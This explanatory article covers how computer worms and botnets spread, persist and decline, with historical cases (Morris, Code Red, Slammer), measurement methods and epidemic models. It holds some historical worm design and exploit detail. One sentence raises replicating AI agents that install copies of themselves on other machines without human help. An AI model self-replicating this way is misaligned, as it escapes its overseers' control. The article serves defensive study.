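# How computer worms and botnets spread, decline and persist

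## What worms and botnets are, and what it means for one to persist

A computer worm is a program that spreads from one computer to another without anyone having to run it. A botnet is a set of infected machines that one operator can command, usually without the owners' knowledge. A worm is one way of collecting machines for a botnet, but many worms include no way to control the machines they infect, and many operators build botnets by tricking people into opening an attachment. Both are forms of malware, or hostile software.

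Some worms, such as Slammer in 2003, reached most of their targets within minutes, while others, such as Conficker, have kept machines infected for years. The difference depends partly on the programs, partly on the people who look after the machines, and partly on what counts as persisting.

### How a worm spreads

A worm first has to find a target. Every machine directly on the internet has a numerical address, and the older and still common numbering system allows only about 4.3 billion of them, so a worm can try addresses in order or at random. This method, called scanning, wastes most of its attempts and is easy to notice, but it requires no prior knowledge. *A Taxonomy of Computer Worms* (Weaver, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) describes other ways to find targets. A worm can use a list of victims that the attacker drew up beforehand, consult a public directory such as the ones that list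 game servers, look for the names of other machines in the infected computer's files, or wait for other machines to make contact.

Next, the worm breaks in through a software flaw, a guessed password or an arrangement by which one machine trusts another. It then has to transfer its code to the new machine. Some worms send everything in the attack itself, while others send a small starter program that fetches the rest. Finally, the new copy has to start running. If the flaw is in a service that is always on, this happens at once, but a worm that can only leave a file on the disk may wait days for someone to log in or restart the machine. Once running, the new copy repeats the cycle, adding one more machine to the search for targets.

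The vulnerable pool is the finite set of machines that a worm can infect at a given time. It shrinks whenever an owner installs a patch, a software update that closes the flaw the worm uses.

Unlike a worm, a virus cannot run on its own. It adds itself to another program and becomes active when somebody runs that program, so it usually spreads more slowly. The distinction is not sharp, and experts have disagreed about particular cases. Spafford wrote in *A Failure to Learn from the Past* (2003) that users had to run the Blaster program of August 2003 by hand, which would mean it was not a worm. That same autumn, Weaver and colleagues correctly described Blaster as attacking a Windows network service and then making the victim download the rest of the program.

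A botnet is a group of infected machines that an operator controls through a command channel. A plain worm can do only what its author wrote into it before release. Botnet malware contacts a command server, a computer from which the operator sends instructions, and carries them out. In some botnets the infected machines pass instructions among themselves instead, so defenders have no single server to seize. Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, warned that anyone who controls a very large number of machines can flood other sites with traffic and steal or corrupt large amounts of data.

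A channel can also carry updates. The Hybris worm looked for new modules in public newsgroups and verified them cryptographically before running them. As Weaver and colleagues pointed out, an author who can update a worm after release can give it new ways of breaking in, and patching the original flaw is then no longer enough to stop it.

### The Morris worm

At about 5 p.m. US Eastern time on 2 November 1988, a program written by Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, began running on a machine at the university. The internet then had roughly 60,000 computers. The program could run only on Sun 3 and VAX machines with a Berkeley version of the Unix operating system, yet within hours it had reached universities and laboratories across the United States.

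Spafford, who worked on the outbreak at Purdue University, describes its operation in detail. The worm read the infected machine's files for the names of other computers and also guessed addresses on the local network. It then had several ways in:

- It used remote logins between machines that trusted each other.
- It sent 536 bytes to a directory service, "finger", that had set aside room for 512; on VAX machines the excess overwrote part of the memory and gave the worm control.
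- It abused a debugging option that many administrators had left switched on in the mail program "sendmail".
- It guessed passwords from a list of 432 words and then from the machine's own spelling dictionary. Some sites reported that over half their passwords fell this way.

After a successful break-in, the worm sent 99 lines of source code to the victim machine, which compiled and ran them. This starter program connected back to the attacking machine and fetched two versions of the main program, one for each kind of computer it could infect. The version that worked loaded itself into memory, deleted its files from the disk and began looking for targets.

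To keep copies from piling up, each new copy of the worm checked for another on the same machine, and if it found one, one of the two was to quit. But one copy in seven skipped the check, and even the copies due to quit spent a long time guessing passwords first. Copies accumulated until the machines stalled. On a gateway computer at the University of Utah, the number of programs waiting to run rose to 100, when the normal number was below 10. The worm contained no code to damage anything, and without this overload it might have gone unnoticed for longer.

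Researchers at Berkeley sent out a first repair, for sendmail, before six the next morning. That afternoon, staff at Purdue found that machines with the repaired sendmail had been reinfected, because the worm could still get in through other flaws. By about nine that evening, Berkeley had posted patches for all the flaws, and Purdue had published a defense that needed no patch. Creating a directory with a specific name in a specific location stopped the worm from installing itself. Most of this advice went out by email, which the worm had slowed or cut off. Even so, most machines were back on the network by 8 November, and traffic was close to normal. Monitoring equipment recorded the last infection attempts in early December.

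This is the earliest large case of burnout, a steep fall in active infections within days or weeks of an outbreak. Conditions were unusually good for burnout because most computers had professional administrators, many of whom knew one another, and infected machines were easy to notice because they slowed to a halt. Within weeks of the outbreak, and after a further break-in on a military network, the US defence research agency DARPA set up the first Computer Emergency Response Team, CERT. In January 1990 a court convicted Morris of a federal crime, and he received probation, community service and a fine.

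Nobody knows exactly how many machines the worm infected. In *The Internet Worm Incident*, Spafford (1991) estimated under 5 per cent of the network. In 2003 he raised his estimate to 5 to 10 per cent, or 3,000 to 6,000 machines.

### Three kinds of persistence

To say that a worm "is still around" can mean several things, and they call for different remedies.

Machine persistence means that a single machine stays infected because nobody notices or removes the malware. It depends on the removal rate, which is the share of infected machines that people clean, patch, switch off or replace in a given time. The Morris worm had little machine persistence because it ran only in memory, so a restart removed it. Malware that writes itself to the disk can last as long as the computer does.

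Restarting a machine in November 1988 did little good while its flaws were open and its neighbours were infected. A worm can keep going even if no single infection lasts long, because cleaned machines catch it again and new vulnerable ones come online, which is called population persistence. Hajime, a botnet of internet-connected household and office devices, is an example. Böck, Levin and colleagues, in *How to Count Bots in Longitudinal Datasets of IP Addresses* (2023), estimated its size in a sample of networks, correcting for changes of address. They found about 4,100 infected machines on an average day but nearly 7,300 over four weeks. The daily total changed only moderately, but which machines were infected kept changing. Infections with Mirai, a better-known botnet of such devices, mostly lasted a few hours. Cleaning machines one at a time achieves little unless somebody also closes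 the flaw. The machines that stay infected or open to infection, and so keep a worm in circulation, are called its reservoir.

Code can also persist after every infection it caused is gone. In a scanning worm, only the break-in routine is specific to one flaw, so the parts that search, copy and report back can be reused. Weaver and colleagues noted that the Slapper worm was the source code of an older worm, Scalper, with a new break-in routine inserted. Patching every machine against Scalper would not have stopped Slapper. This is lineage persistence, which requires people who have the code and a reason to use it, but no surviving infected machine.

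Evidence of one kind of persistence can easily be mistaken for evidence of another. The infection attempts of December 1988 may have come from computers left infected for a month or from computers reinfected the day before, and a record of traffic does not show which.

Past worms and botnets have attracted new interest because of replicating AI agents, which are AI systems that install working copies of themselves on other computers without human help. One question is whether such agents would die out, as the Morris worm did, or persist, and if they persisted, in which of these senses.

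### How defenders observe an infection

There is no register of infected machines. Researchers infer their number from traffic, mostly with three instruments.

A network telescope is a block of unused internet addresses whose incoming traffic reveals scanning worms. Nobody has a good reason to contact an address with no computer behind it, so whatever arrives is a by-product of scanning, attacks or error. How soon a telescope registers an infected machine depends on its size. Suppose that it covers a share *p* of all addresses and that the machine tries *r* random addresses a second. The chance that at least one attempt has landed in the telescope after *T* seconds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*rT*), and the average wait is 1/(*rp*) seconds. Moore, Shannon and colleagues (2004), in *Network Telescopes*, worked this out for a machine that tries ten addresses a second:

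| Addresses in the telescope | Average wait for the first contact | Wait for a 95% chance of contact |
|---|---|---|
| 16.8 million (1/256 of the total) | 25.6 seconds | 1.3 minutes |
| 65,536 | 1.8 hours | 5.5 hours |
| 256 | 19 days | 58 days |
| 1 | over 13 years | over 40 years |

Even the largest telescope in the table has less than a 4 per cent chance of registering a machine that tries only ten addresses. The arithmetic also applies only to worms that pick their targets evenly at random. The Morris worm did not, so a telescope would have registered little of it.

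The assumption has become weaker with time. Attackers know where the old telescopes are and can avoid them, and owners have been taking back the address blocks that the telescopes use. The large telescope at the University of California San Diego is down to 64 per cent of its original size. *A Multi-Cloud View of Internet Background Radiation* (Kempen, Mok and colleagues, 2026) compared it over about two weeks in April 2025 with a smaller, little-known Dutch telescope and with 336 addresses rented from cloud companies. Only 0.6 per cent of some 941,000 scanning sources appeared in all three. Size must explain much of this low overlap, since 336 addresses catch very little, but it does not easily explain why the rented addresses also picked up 6,800 scanners that neither telescope identified.

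A sinkhole is a server that defenders run to receive the connections infected machines try to make to their operator. Defenders typically register or seize the domain names that the malware looks up and point them at this server. Infected machines then contact the sinkhole on their own, even if they never scan. This makes a sinkhole well suited to tracking an old infection over years, provided the malware tries to contact its operator at all. A sinkhole undercounts infections when machines are offline or when a company's network blocks the botnet's known domain names, which keeps machines on that network from reaching the sinkhole. Security researcher Jose Nazario described both causes of undercounting, according to Threatpost.

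A honeypot is a decoy machine that defenders set up for attackers to break into, so that they can record the attack. Most telescopes never reply to incoming traffic, so they often record little more than the first attempt to connect. A honeypot does reply and can capture the malware itself, which lets researchers identify its lineage. But telescopes watch at a much larger scale and without involving live systems, as *Internet-Scale Measurement of React2Shell Exploitation Using an Active Network Telescope* (2026) points out.

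### Why addresses are not machines

Telescopes and sinkholes record internet addresses, but counting addresses can overstate the number of infected machines because internet providers change their customers' addresses, sometimes every day. Böck and colleagues measured this error using a known number of small measuring devices that volunteers around the world keep on their home networks, each with a permanent identity number. Counting addresses gave 1.14 times the true number of devices over a day, 2.06 times over a week and 5.12 times over 28 days. An infection of constant size will therefore seem to grow for as long as researchers keep adding new addresses to the total.

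Address sharing, by contrast, makes a count of addresses lower than the number of infected machines. Devices in a household or office usually share one public address, and some providers put many customers behind a single address. In the Hajime data, 9.5 per cent of addresses had two or more infected machines at the same time. The proportion of shared addresses is at least that high, because the figure leaves out addresses shared by one infected machine and several healthy ones.

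Researchers often count over an hour or less to avoid counting a machine again when its address changes, but they then miss every machine that is off during that time. Böck and colleagues count over longer periods and correct for the changes. If a provider changes addresses every *d* days, a machine that is always on will use an average of (*T* + *d*)/*d* addresses in *T* days. With daily changes, that is eight addresses in a week, because the week usually begins and ends partway through a machine's use of an address, so eight addresses count as one machine. For Hajime, this correction reduced 33,496 addresses seen over 28 days to about 7,300 machines. It requires data on how often each provider changes addresses, which were available for only 1.5 per cent of Hajime's addresses, and it does not account for machines that share an address.

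A decline in measured size is more trustworthy than a single total, as long as every count used the same instrument and covered the same length of time. Comparing totals for different botnets is much riskier, because providers change their customers' addresses at different rates and botnets differ in which providers' customers they infect. The word "size" is also ambiguous. Rajab and colleagues complained in *Size Matters, But What Does It Mean?* (2007) that there was little agreement on what it referred to, and the number of machines ever infected can be far higher than the number an operator can reach at a given time.

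Published estimates of how many machines are infected can differ tenfold. The security company Arbor estimated that Blaster had infected 800,000 machines, and Microsoft later reported 8 million. Not all the errors are honest mistakes. According to eWeek's *Botnet Sizes Exaggerated to Gain More Funding for Defenses*, a 2011 review by the European Union's network security agency, ENISA, found that botnet estimates were inaccurate and that there was plenty of incentive to exaggerate them.

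## Mathematical models of how infections spread, peak and decline

Researchers model worms with equations borrowed from epidemiology. They sort machines into groups, such as vulnerable and infected, and calculate how quickly machines move between them. In these models, whether a worm dies out or persists depends mainly on whether cleaned machines can be infected again and whether new vulnerable machines keep appearing.

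| Assumption | Long-run result |
|---|---|
| Fixed pool, nobody cleans or patches | Every vulnerable machine stays infected |
| Fixed pool, cleaned machines become immune | Burnout |
| Fixed pool, cleaned machines can catch the worm again | Lasting infection if the reproduction number is above 1, otherwise extinction |
| Cleaned machines become immune, but new vulnerable ones arrive | Lasting infection if enough of them arrive |

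### Growth in a fixed pool

Suppose that the vulnerable pool holds *N* machines, that *I* of them are infected, and that nobody patches or cleans anything. Each infected machine tries *r* random addresses an hour out of about 4.3 billion, so it hits any particular machine at an average rate of β = *r*/4.3 billion an hour. At the start, when nearly the whole pool is clean, one infected machine causes *K* = β*N* new infections an hour. Later, a share *I*/*N* of its hits fall on machines that already have the worm. The number of infected machines therefore grows at the rate

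d*I*/d*t* = *K I* (1 − *I*/*N*),

where *t* is time in hours. This is logistic growth. While *I* is small, infections double every 0.69/*K* hours (0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2). Growth in absolute numbers is fastest when half the pool is infected, and then it tails off as targets run out. If *T* is the moment at which half the pool is infected, the infected share at time *t* is 1/(1 + e^(−*K*(*t* − *T*))).

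Staniford and colleagues fitted this curve to Code Red, a worm that attacked Microsoft web servers in July 2001. A first version of the analysis, Staniford's *Code-Red* (2001), appeared on a security mailing list less than eight hours after the worm switched itself off. Fitting the curve to the hourly number of infection attempts arriving at one network gave *K* = 1.8 an hour. When the worm restarted on 1 August, the same fit gave 0.7. The code had not changed, so *r* was the same, and the lower *K* implies that the pool had shrunk to a little under 40 per cent of its former size in eleven days.

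The formula for *K* also implies that a worm spreads faster when it scans faster. In a simulated pool of 300,000 machines, a worm making ten attempts a second per machine needed several hours to spread, and its curve matched the logistic one. At 100 attempts a second, it took under an hour. It took about 15 minutes when it also started from a list of 10,000 likely victims and its copies divided the remaining addresses among themselves.

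A starting list helps so much because most of the doublings happen while hardly any machines are infected. Going from one machine to *M* machines takes log₂ *M* doublings. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, put the doubling time at about 37 minutes for Code Red and 8.5 seconds for Slammer, which attacked Microsoft database software in January 2003. Unchecked doubling at those speeds gives the following times:

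| | Code Red | Slammer |
|---|---|---|
| Infected machines | 359,000 | 75,000 |
| Doublings from one machine | 18.5 | 16.2 |
| Doubling time | 37 minutes | 8.5 seconds |
| Calculated time | 11.4 hours | 138 seconds |
| Recorded outbreak | about 14 hours, until the worm stopped itself | peak scanning after about 3 minutes; over 90% of the pool within 10 |

The calculated times should be too short, because doubling slows as the pool fills. In the logistic model, reaching 90 per cent of the pool takes a little over three doubling times longer, for a total of about 13 hours for Code Red and 165 seconds for Slammer. A list of 10,000 machines would have cut the first 13 doublings, or eight hours, from Code Red's spread.

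The published growth rates do not quite agree. A *K* of 1.8 an hour means doubling every 23 minutes, and at that rate Code Red would reach 359,000 machines in seven hours. For Slammer, Moore and colleagues equate seven new infections a minute with a doubling time of 8.5 seconds, but that is the time one machine takes to infect one other. In the logistic model the new victims also spread the worm, so seven a minute would mean doubling every 5.9 seconds. The calculated times are therefore accurate to within a factor of about two.

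For Slammer, the logistic model failed early. According to the slides *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer SQL Worm*, Slammer behaved like a classic scanning worm for only about the first 40 seconds. After that, it was filling the network links it needed to spread. In *Inside the Slammer Worm*, Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) estimated that each infected machine averaged 4,000 infection attempts a second during the early growth. At that rate, 75,000 machines would have made 300 million attempts a second, but the total levelled off at around 55 million. The model treats β as a constant, but for Slammer β fell by roughly four-fifths within minutes.

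### Removal and the reproduction number

Now let γ be the removal rate per hour, and assume that a removed machine is immune from then on. Let *S* be the number of machines that are vulnerable but not yet infected. Then

d*S*/d*t* = −β*SI*

d*I*/d*t* = β*SI* − γ*I*.

This is the Kermack–McKendrick model, which epidemiologists use for diseases that leave people immune. An infection lasts 1/γ hours on average, and in a fully vulnerable pool it causes *K* new ones an hour. The reproduction number, the average number of new infections one infected machine causes in a fully vulnerable pool before its removal, is therefore

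*R*₀ = *K*/γ = β*N*/γ.

In the second equation, infections grow only while β*S* is larger than γ, or equivalently while the vulnerable share *S*/*N* is above 1/*R*₀. If *R*₀ is below 1, infections never grow. If *R*₀ is above 1, they rise until the vulnerable share has dropped to 1/*R*₀ and then fall. Nothing in this model adds to *S*, so infections cannot rise again and the worm burns out.

Burnout can leave part of the pool uninfected. The share *z* that is ever infected satisfies *z* = 1 − e^(−*R*₀*z*), which gives 80 per cent for *R*₀ = 2 and 58 per cent for *R*₀ = 1.5. Patching a share *p* of the pool in advance multiplies *R*₀ by 1 − *p*, so preventing an outbreak requires *p* to exceed 1 − 1/*R*₀. This threshold is high for a fast worm. If owners had taken a day on average to clean a machine of Code Red, its *R*₀ in July would have been 43, and preventing the outbreak would have required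 patching about 98 per cent of the pool. On the same assumption, the patching done by August lowered *R*₀ to about 17, which slowed the second outbreak but was far from enough to stop it.

Owners also patch machines that are still clean, and they do more of it once they have heard of an outbreak. Zou, Gong and Towsley (2002), in *Code Red Worm Propagation Modeling and Analysis*, added this to the Kermack–McKendrick equations together with congestion. In their "two-factor" model, owners of clean machines patch at the rate μ*SJ*, where *J* is the number of machines infected so far and μ is a constant, so patching speeds up as the outbreak grows. Congestion lowers the infection rate according to

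β = β₀(1 − *I*/*N*)^η,

where β₀ is the rate at the start and η sets how strongly congestion slows the worm.

With suitable constants, the number of infected machines in the two-factor model peaks and then declines, whereas the logistic curve can only rise. The decline matches the records of 19 July, when Code Red's scanning dropped during the last hours before its programmed stop at midnight. The two models also give different estimates of how far the worm had spread by 19:00 UTC that day. Staniford and colleagues concluded that it had found nearly all the vulnerable servers online, but the share in the two-factor model is about 60 per cent.

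Zou and colleagues chose their constants to make the curves match, so the match shows that countermeasures and congestion could together have produced the decline, but not how much each contributed. Their equations also treat every removed machine as immune, although restarting a server removed Code Red and left the server open to reinfection. Chance had little effect. In a hundred simulated outbreaks among a million machines, each starting with ten infected, the curves never differed by more than 0.23 per cent of the machines.

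### Reinfection

Cleaning a machine without closing the flaw returns it to the vulnerable pool. Every machine is then either infected or vulnerable, so *S* = *N* − *I*, and

d*I*/d*t* = β*I*(*N* − *I*) − γ*I*.

The reproduction number is still β*N*/γ, but the outcome is different. Setting the rate of change to zero gives a steady level of

*I*/*N* = 1 − 1/*R*₀.

If *R*₀ is 5, 80 per cent of the machines are infected at any time, and new infections exactly replace the ones that owners remove. If *R*₀ is below 1, the only steady level of infection is zero.

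Kephart and White, who worked at IBM, applied this kind of model to computer viruses in 1991. They represented machines as points in a network, joined by links along which a virus could pass, and showed that an infection dies out if it spreads too slowly relative to its removal. If machines have ⟨*k*⟩ links on average, an infection can persist only when the ratio of the infection rate per link to the removal rate exceeds 1/⟨*k*⟩. This epidemic threshold is equivalent to *R*₀ = 1. In *Computer Viruses*, White, Kephart and Chess (1995) illustrate it with simulations of 100 machines. Infections rose to a plateau when infected machines passed on the virus five times as fast as owners removed it. When spread was 10 per cent slower than removal, a few machines caught the virus and it soon disappeared.

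A virus above the threshold can still die out by chance while only a few machines have it. In the simplest version of the model, an outbreak that starts from one machine fails with probability 1/*R*₀. In a finite network, even the plateau eventually ends because every machine happens to be clean at the same moment, but Chakrabarti, Wang and colleagues point out in *Epidemic Thresholds in Real Networks* (2008) that this could take as long as the age of the universe.

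Reinfection makes restarting a device nearly useless against malware that exists only in memory. Suppose an owner restarts a device every 30 days (720 hours) and the worm reinfects it one hour later. In each cycle the device is clean for one hour and infected for 719, or 99.9 per cent of the time. Restarting it every day would only lower this to 96 per cent. The one-hour wait equals 1/(β*I*) in the model, so it depends on how many other devices are infected. If all the owners restarted their devices at the same moment, no infected device would be left to spread the worm again.

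The threshold model explains some of the early virus data well. For six years White and colleagues recorded incidents among several hundred thousand office PCs. Fewer than 10 per cent of the thousands of known viruses ever turned up. In *Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence* (1993), Kephart and White attributed this partly to many viruses being below the threshold. Form, a virus that spread on diskettes, became more common for about two years and then levelled off.

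However, growth was much slower than the exponential growth the simple equation predicts. Kephart and White attributed this to people exchanging software mostly within small circles, where a virus soon reaches machines that already have it. The plateaus were also very low. A plateau at 1 per cent of machines requires *R*₀ = 1.01, and many unrelated viruses are unlikely to all have reproduction numbers so close to 1 by chance.

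### Networks with highly connected machines

Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani proposed a solution to this puzzle in *Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks* (2001). Their model still allowed reinfection but used a network structure found in many real networks, where most members have few links and a few hubs have very many. Hubs catch an infection often and pass it to many neighbours, which can pass it back.

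In the network they analysed, the share of machines with *k* links falls in proportion to 1/*k*³, and no machine has fewer than *m* links. Let λ be the infection rate per link divided by the removal rate. For small λ, the long-run infected share is roughly

2e^(−1/(*m*λ)),

which is never zero, so in a very large network of this kind there is no threshold. With *m* = 3 the average machine has six links. If every machine had exactly six, an infection would need λ above about 0.17 to last. On the network with hubs, λ = 0.1 leaves about 7 per cent of machines infected and λ = 0.05 leaves about 0.3 per cent. Low, lasting levels therefore appear over a wide range of spreading rates, without any coincidence.

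They compared the model with *Virus Bulletin* reports on 814 viruses from February 1996 to March 2000. Many viruses disappeared within two months. The rest died out at a steady rate, with characteristic lifetimes of about 14 months for viruses in document files and disk start-up sectors and six to nine months for viruses in program files. Anti-virus software was usually available within days or weeks, so the long lifetimes had more to do with how slowly people adopted it. Simulated outbreaks on networks with hubs showed the same sharp drop followed by a steady decline. The lifetimes are for whole strains, so they are of little use for estimating how long any one computer stayed infected.

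In eWeek's *Under the Microscope*, a researcher named Lloyd objected that the absence of a threshold depends on reinfection. Draief, Ganesh and Massoulie (2006), in *Thresholds for virus spread on networks*, analysed the case in which cured machines become immune. They found that an outbreak starting from few machines stays small if the ratio of the cure rate to the infection rate is larger than the network's spectral radius, which measures how well connected it is. Chakrabarti and colleagues used the spectral radius to derive a threshold for networks with reinfection. They also criticised the formula for networks with hubs because it relies on the exponent 3, which many real networks do not have, and treats all networks with the same distribution of links alike. On their analysis, a real network with large hubs does have a threshold, though it may be very low.

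Hubs matter much less for scanning worms. A worm like Code Red can reach any address on the open internet directly, so Zou and colleagues left network structure out of their model. The result about hubs is more relevant to malware that spreads through email contacts or lists of trusted machines.

### An inflow of new vulnerable machines

A worm can also last when every cleaned machine becomes immune, provided that new vulnerable machines keep coming online. They might be new devices sold with the flaw or old computers whose owners reinstall software without the patch. Let *b* be the number that arrive each day, let *p* be the share of clean vulnerable machines that owners patch or retire each day, and measure β and γ per day as well:

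d*S*/d*t* = *b* − β*SI* − *pS*

d*I*/d*t* = β*SI* − γ*I*.

For a lasting infection both rates of change have to be zero. The second equation then gives *S* = γ/β, and putting this into the first gives

*I* = *b*/γ − *p*/β.

If owners rarely patch a clean machine, *p* is close to zero and the lasting number of infections is *b*/γ, the daily inflow multiplied by the average length of an infection. With 1,000 new vulnerable machines a day and infections that last 100 days, about 100,000 machines are infected at any time. This formula does not include the worm's scanning speed, so a slow worm would reach about the same level as a fast one but take longer.

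Patching clean machines can still end the infection. Without the worm, the number of vulnerable machines would settle at *b*/*p*. The reproduction number is therefore β*b*/(*p*γ), and the infection lasts only if this is above 1.

Infections can rise and fall before settling at the lasting level. A fast worm uses up most of the pool of vulnerable machines and declines, then infections rise again as the pool refills. *Analyzing and Modeling Real-World Phenomena with Complex Networks* (2007), a survey, describes work by Hayashi and colleagues in which the number of infected computers oscillated as new users joined a network. If the number reaches zero in a trough, the worm is gone until somebody releases it again. Staniford and colleagues described a design that can survive troughs better. Its copies stop searching when they no longer find targets and start again at set times, which would catch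 machines that had come online or lost their patches in the meantime.

Measurements offer less support for this model than for the others. Code Red returned every month in late 2001, stronger each time, and Staniford and colleagues did not know why. One possible cause is new unpatched servers. Another is that Code Red II, an unrelated worm that had been competing for the same machines, disappeared in October.

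### What the models leave out

A model's good fit to an outbreak's first day is almost no evidence of how well it describes later years. In all these models, early growth happens at the rate *K* − γ, where γ is the removal rate. With Code Red's *K* of 1.8 an hour, cleaning the average machine within a day lowers the growth rate from 1.80 to 1.76, a difference too small to detect in any traffic record. Yet the removal rate, along with reinfection and inflow, determines whether the worm lasts, and estimating these requires long records such as those on Conficker.

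Equations also cannot predict behavior that a worm's author has programmed. Code Red stopped spreading at midnight because its code checked the date, and it came back in August partly because some infected machines had wrong clocks. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that one can foresee such events only by reading the code.

The models also use one removal rate for all machines. Suppose instead that the owners of half the infected machines remove 10 per cent of their infections a day, and the owners of the other half remove 0.1 per cent. If every machine had the average rate of about 5 per cent, and no new infections occurred, 5 per cent of the infections would be left after 60 days and practically none after a year. With two groups, 47 per cent are left after 60 days and 35 per cent after a year, nearly all of them on the neglected machines. A forecast based on the average removal rate in the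 first weeks would therefore badly underestimate how long the infection lasts.

The hardest thing to model is how removal rates change when people react. The two-factor model ties patching to the number of machines infected so far. *The Impact of Countermeasure Propagation on the Prevalence of Computer Viruses* (Chen and Carley, 2004) instead simulates patches and warnings that spread through their own network alongside the virus. People may also react when few machines are infected. In early 1992 the news media warned that the Michelangelo virus would wipe millions of hard disks on 6 March. The virus was rare, but White and colleagues describe people queuing around the block for anti-virus software. In the two weeks before the date, reports of all kinds of viruses rose sharply because so many people were looking, and these people found the Stoned virus about three times as often as Michelangelo.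 Incidents then stayed below their pre-scare level for a few months before rising again.

Removal can speed up even when users don't know they have a virus. Jerusalem, a virus that infected program files, had reached a steady level by the end of 1990, as the reinfection model predicts. Then PC users moved to Windows 3.0 and 3.1, which often would not start on a machine with Jerusalem in memory. Owners had to repair or reinstall their systems before they could work again, which also removed the virus. White and colleagues recorded only five incidents in 1994, whereas a forecast based on the 1990 removal rate would have shown no decline.

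## Traffic measurements of Code Red, Slammer and other fast worms

The fast worms of 2001 to 2004 infected most of the machines they could reach within minutes or hours, and in most cases their traffic fell steeply within days. The logistic model does not include this decline, since in it a worm that has infected every vulnerable machine stays at its peak indefinitely. Network telescopes recorded the worms' growth in detail, but the decline is harder to interpret, because a machine's traffic stops reaching a telescope whether its owner has patched, restarted or unplugged it or a provider has blocked its traffic.

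### Code Red

On 18 June 2001 the security company eEye announced a flaw in Microsoft's web server software, and Microsoft released a patch eight days later. The first version of Code Red appeared on 12 July. It spread slowly because its random number generator always started from the same value, so every copy tried the same addresses in the same order. A corrected version began to spread at about 10:00 UTC on 19 July. Moore, Shannon and Brown (2002), in *Code-Red: a case study on the spread and victims of an Internet worm*, counted more than 359,000 infected addresses in under 14 hours, with over 2,000 new ones a minute at the peak. Their main instrument was a network telescope covering 16.8 million addresses.

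Code Red took the date from the infected machine's clock. It spread from the 1st to the 19th of each month, flooded an address of the White House website from the 20th to the 28th, and then did nothing. On 19 July, a few machines stopped spreading the worm during the day, but most stopped in the last hour before midnight UTC, when the date changed. Thousands of separate owners would not all have stopped the worm in the same hour, so its built-in calendar clearly caused the drop.

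Code Red existed only in memory, so restarting a machine removed it, but the machine was often reinfected soon afterward. With 359,000 machines each making about 11 infection attempts a second, an address received an attempt about every 18 minutes on average. CAIDA, the San Diego research group that studied the outbreak, reported that many machines caught the worm while their owners were installing the patch.

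Machines with wrong clocks restarted the outbreak on 1 August, and the worm reached about 275,000 addresses by midnight.

Moore, Shannon and Brown tested servers directly to find out how many owners had patched them, since traffic could not show this. Every day from 24 July to 28 August they picked 10,000 addresses at random from the 359,000 and checked whether the server still had the flaw. In the last week of July the number of patched machines grew by an average of only 1.5 per cent a day, despite heavy news coverage and predictions that the worm would return. About 32 per cent had the patch when the worm returned, and the share then rose to 64 per cent. On 14 August the share of patched machines was 66 per cent in the United Kingdom, 60 per cent in the United States, 20 per cent in South Korea and 13 per cent in China.

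These percentages cover only servers that answered. At home.com, the identifiable provider with the most infected addresses, 44 per cent of the checks reached an unpatched server and 5 per cent a patched one, while most of the rest got no connection. Some of those machines had probably changed address or been switched off. For others, the owner may have disabled the web server or the provider may have blocked web traffic, which would also have stopped the worm from spreading through them. The share of machines out of the worm's reach may therefore have been higher than the survey suggests.

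Estimates of how much of the pool of vulnerable machines was left by 1 August differ. The growth rates that Staniford and colleagues fitted imply a little under 40 per cent, the survey implies 68 per cent, and the daily totals of 359,000 infections in July and 275,000 in August imply 77 per cent. The daily totals are a poor guide because the August outbreak had a full day to run and the July one had 14 hours. The growth rates are also indirect evidence, since filtering could have slowed the worm without any patching. The survey is the most direct measure of the three.

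Many owners of infected computers probably did not know they had anything to patch. The number of active infections rose sharply at about 8 a.m. local time and fell in the afternoon and evening. Companies rarely switch off real web servers at night, so Moore, Shannon and Brown suspected that the machines going offline were office desktops running a web server without their users' knowledge. Shutting down such a computer would have erased Code Red, but it would have been reinfected after starting up the next day.

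This became less certain on 4 August with the release of Code Red II, an unrelated program that used the same flaw and survived restarts. It installed a back door through which anyone could run commands on the machine, waited a day, restarted the machine and began scanning, mostly at nearby addresses. The telescope recorded only connection requests, which looked the same for both worms. Although machines were being patched, Moore, Shannon and Brown saw no significant change in either worm's activity between August and 1 October, when Code Red II was programmed to stop.

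The back doors that Code Red II installed stayed open after the worm's end date. Nimda, a worm released on 18 September 2001, spread in at least five ways, one of which was through these back doors. A machine that Code Red II had infected could therefore be open to Nimda even after its owner had patched the original flaw.

### Slammer

Slammer attacked Microsoft's SQL Server database software at about 05:30 UTC on 25 January 2003, six months after Microsoft had released a patch. The worm was 376 bytes long and, with its addressing information, fitted into a single packet of 404 bytes. Code Red had to open a connection and wait for a reply before it could send its roughly 4,000 bytes, so waiting limited its speed. Slammer sent its packet to one random address after another without waiting, as fast as the machine's internet connection allowed. The fastest machine that Moore and colleagues recorded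 made 26,000 attempts a second.

The number of machines infected by Slammer doubled every 8.5 seconds at first, and the worm infected over 90 per cent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. Moore and colleagues recorded 74,856 infected addresses in the first half hour. The true total was higher, because some copies of the worm never tried an address that the researchers were monitoring. Mistakes in the worm's random number generator confined each copy to part of the address space.

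The congestion that slowed Slammer's growth also made infections hard to overlook, though it did not remove the worm from any machine. John Kristoff, who worked on a university network at the time, recalled in APNIC's *Slammer* (2023) that a handful of infected machines had saturated the university's internet connection.

Within an hour, many network operators were blocking traffic to port 1434, the numbered channel on which the vulnerable service listened. Slammer was unusually easy to filter because little important internet traffic used that port, whereas blocking the web port everywhere to stop Code Red would have done more harm than the worm did. The filters relieved the congestion but came too late to limit the spread, because nearly every vulnerable machine was already infected.

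Slammer, too, existed only in memory, so a restart removed it. But at the worm's peak of 55 million attempts a second, the average address received one every 78 seconds, and an unpatched server would have been reinfected little more than a minute after restarting. Once filters had reduced the traffic, owners could restart a machine and install the patch before it was reinfected. Filtering, restarting and patching therefore depended on one another, and it makes little sense to assign each a percentage of the decline.

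A drop in traffic is also weak evidence that the infections are gone. Moore and colleagues pointed out that a more sophisticated worm could have stopped scanning once it had infected every vulnerable machine. It would then have remained on more than 75,000 machines, many of which defenders might never have identified.

### Witty

The Witty worm attacked firewall products from Internet Security Systems on the evening of 19 March 2004, US Pacific time, one day after the company announced the flaw it exploited and released corrected software. Only about 12,000 machines were vulnerable, and their owners cared enough about security to run a firewall.

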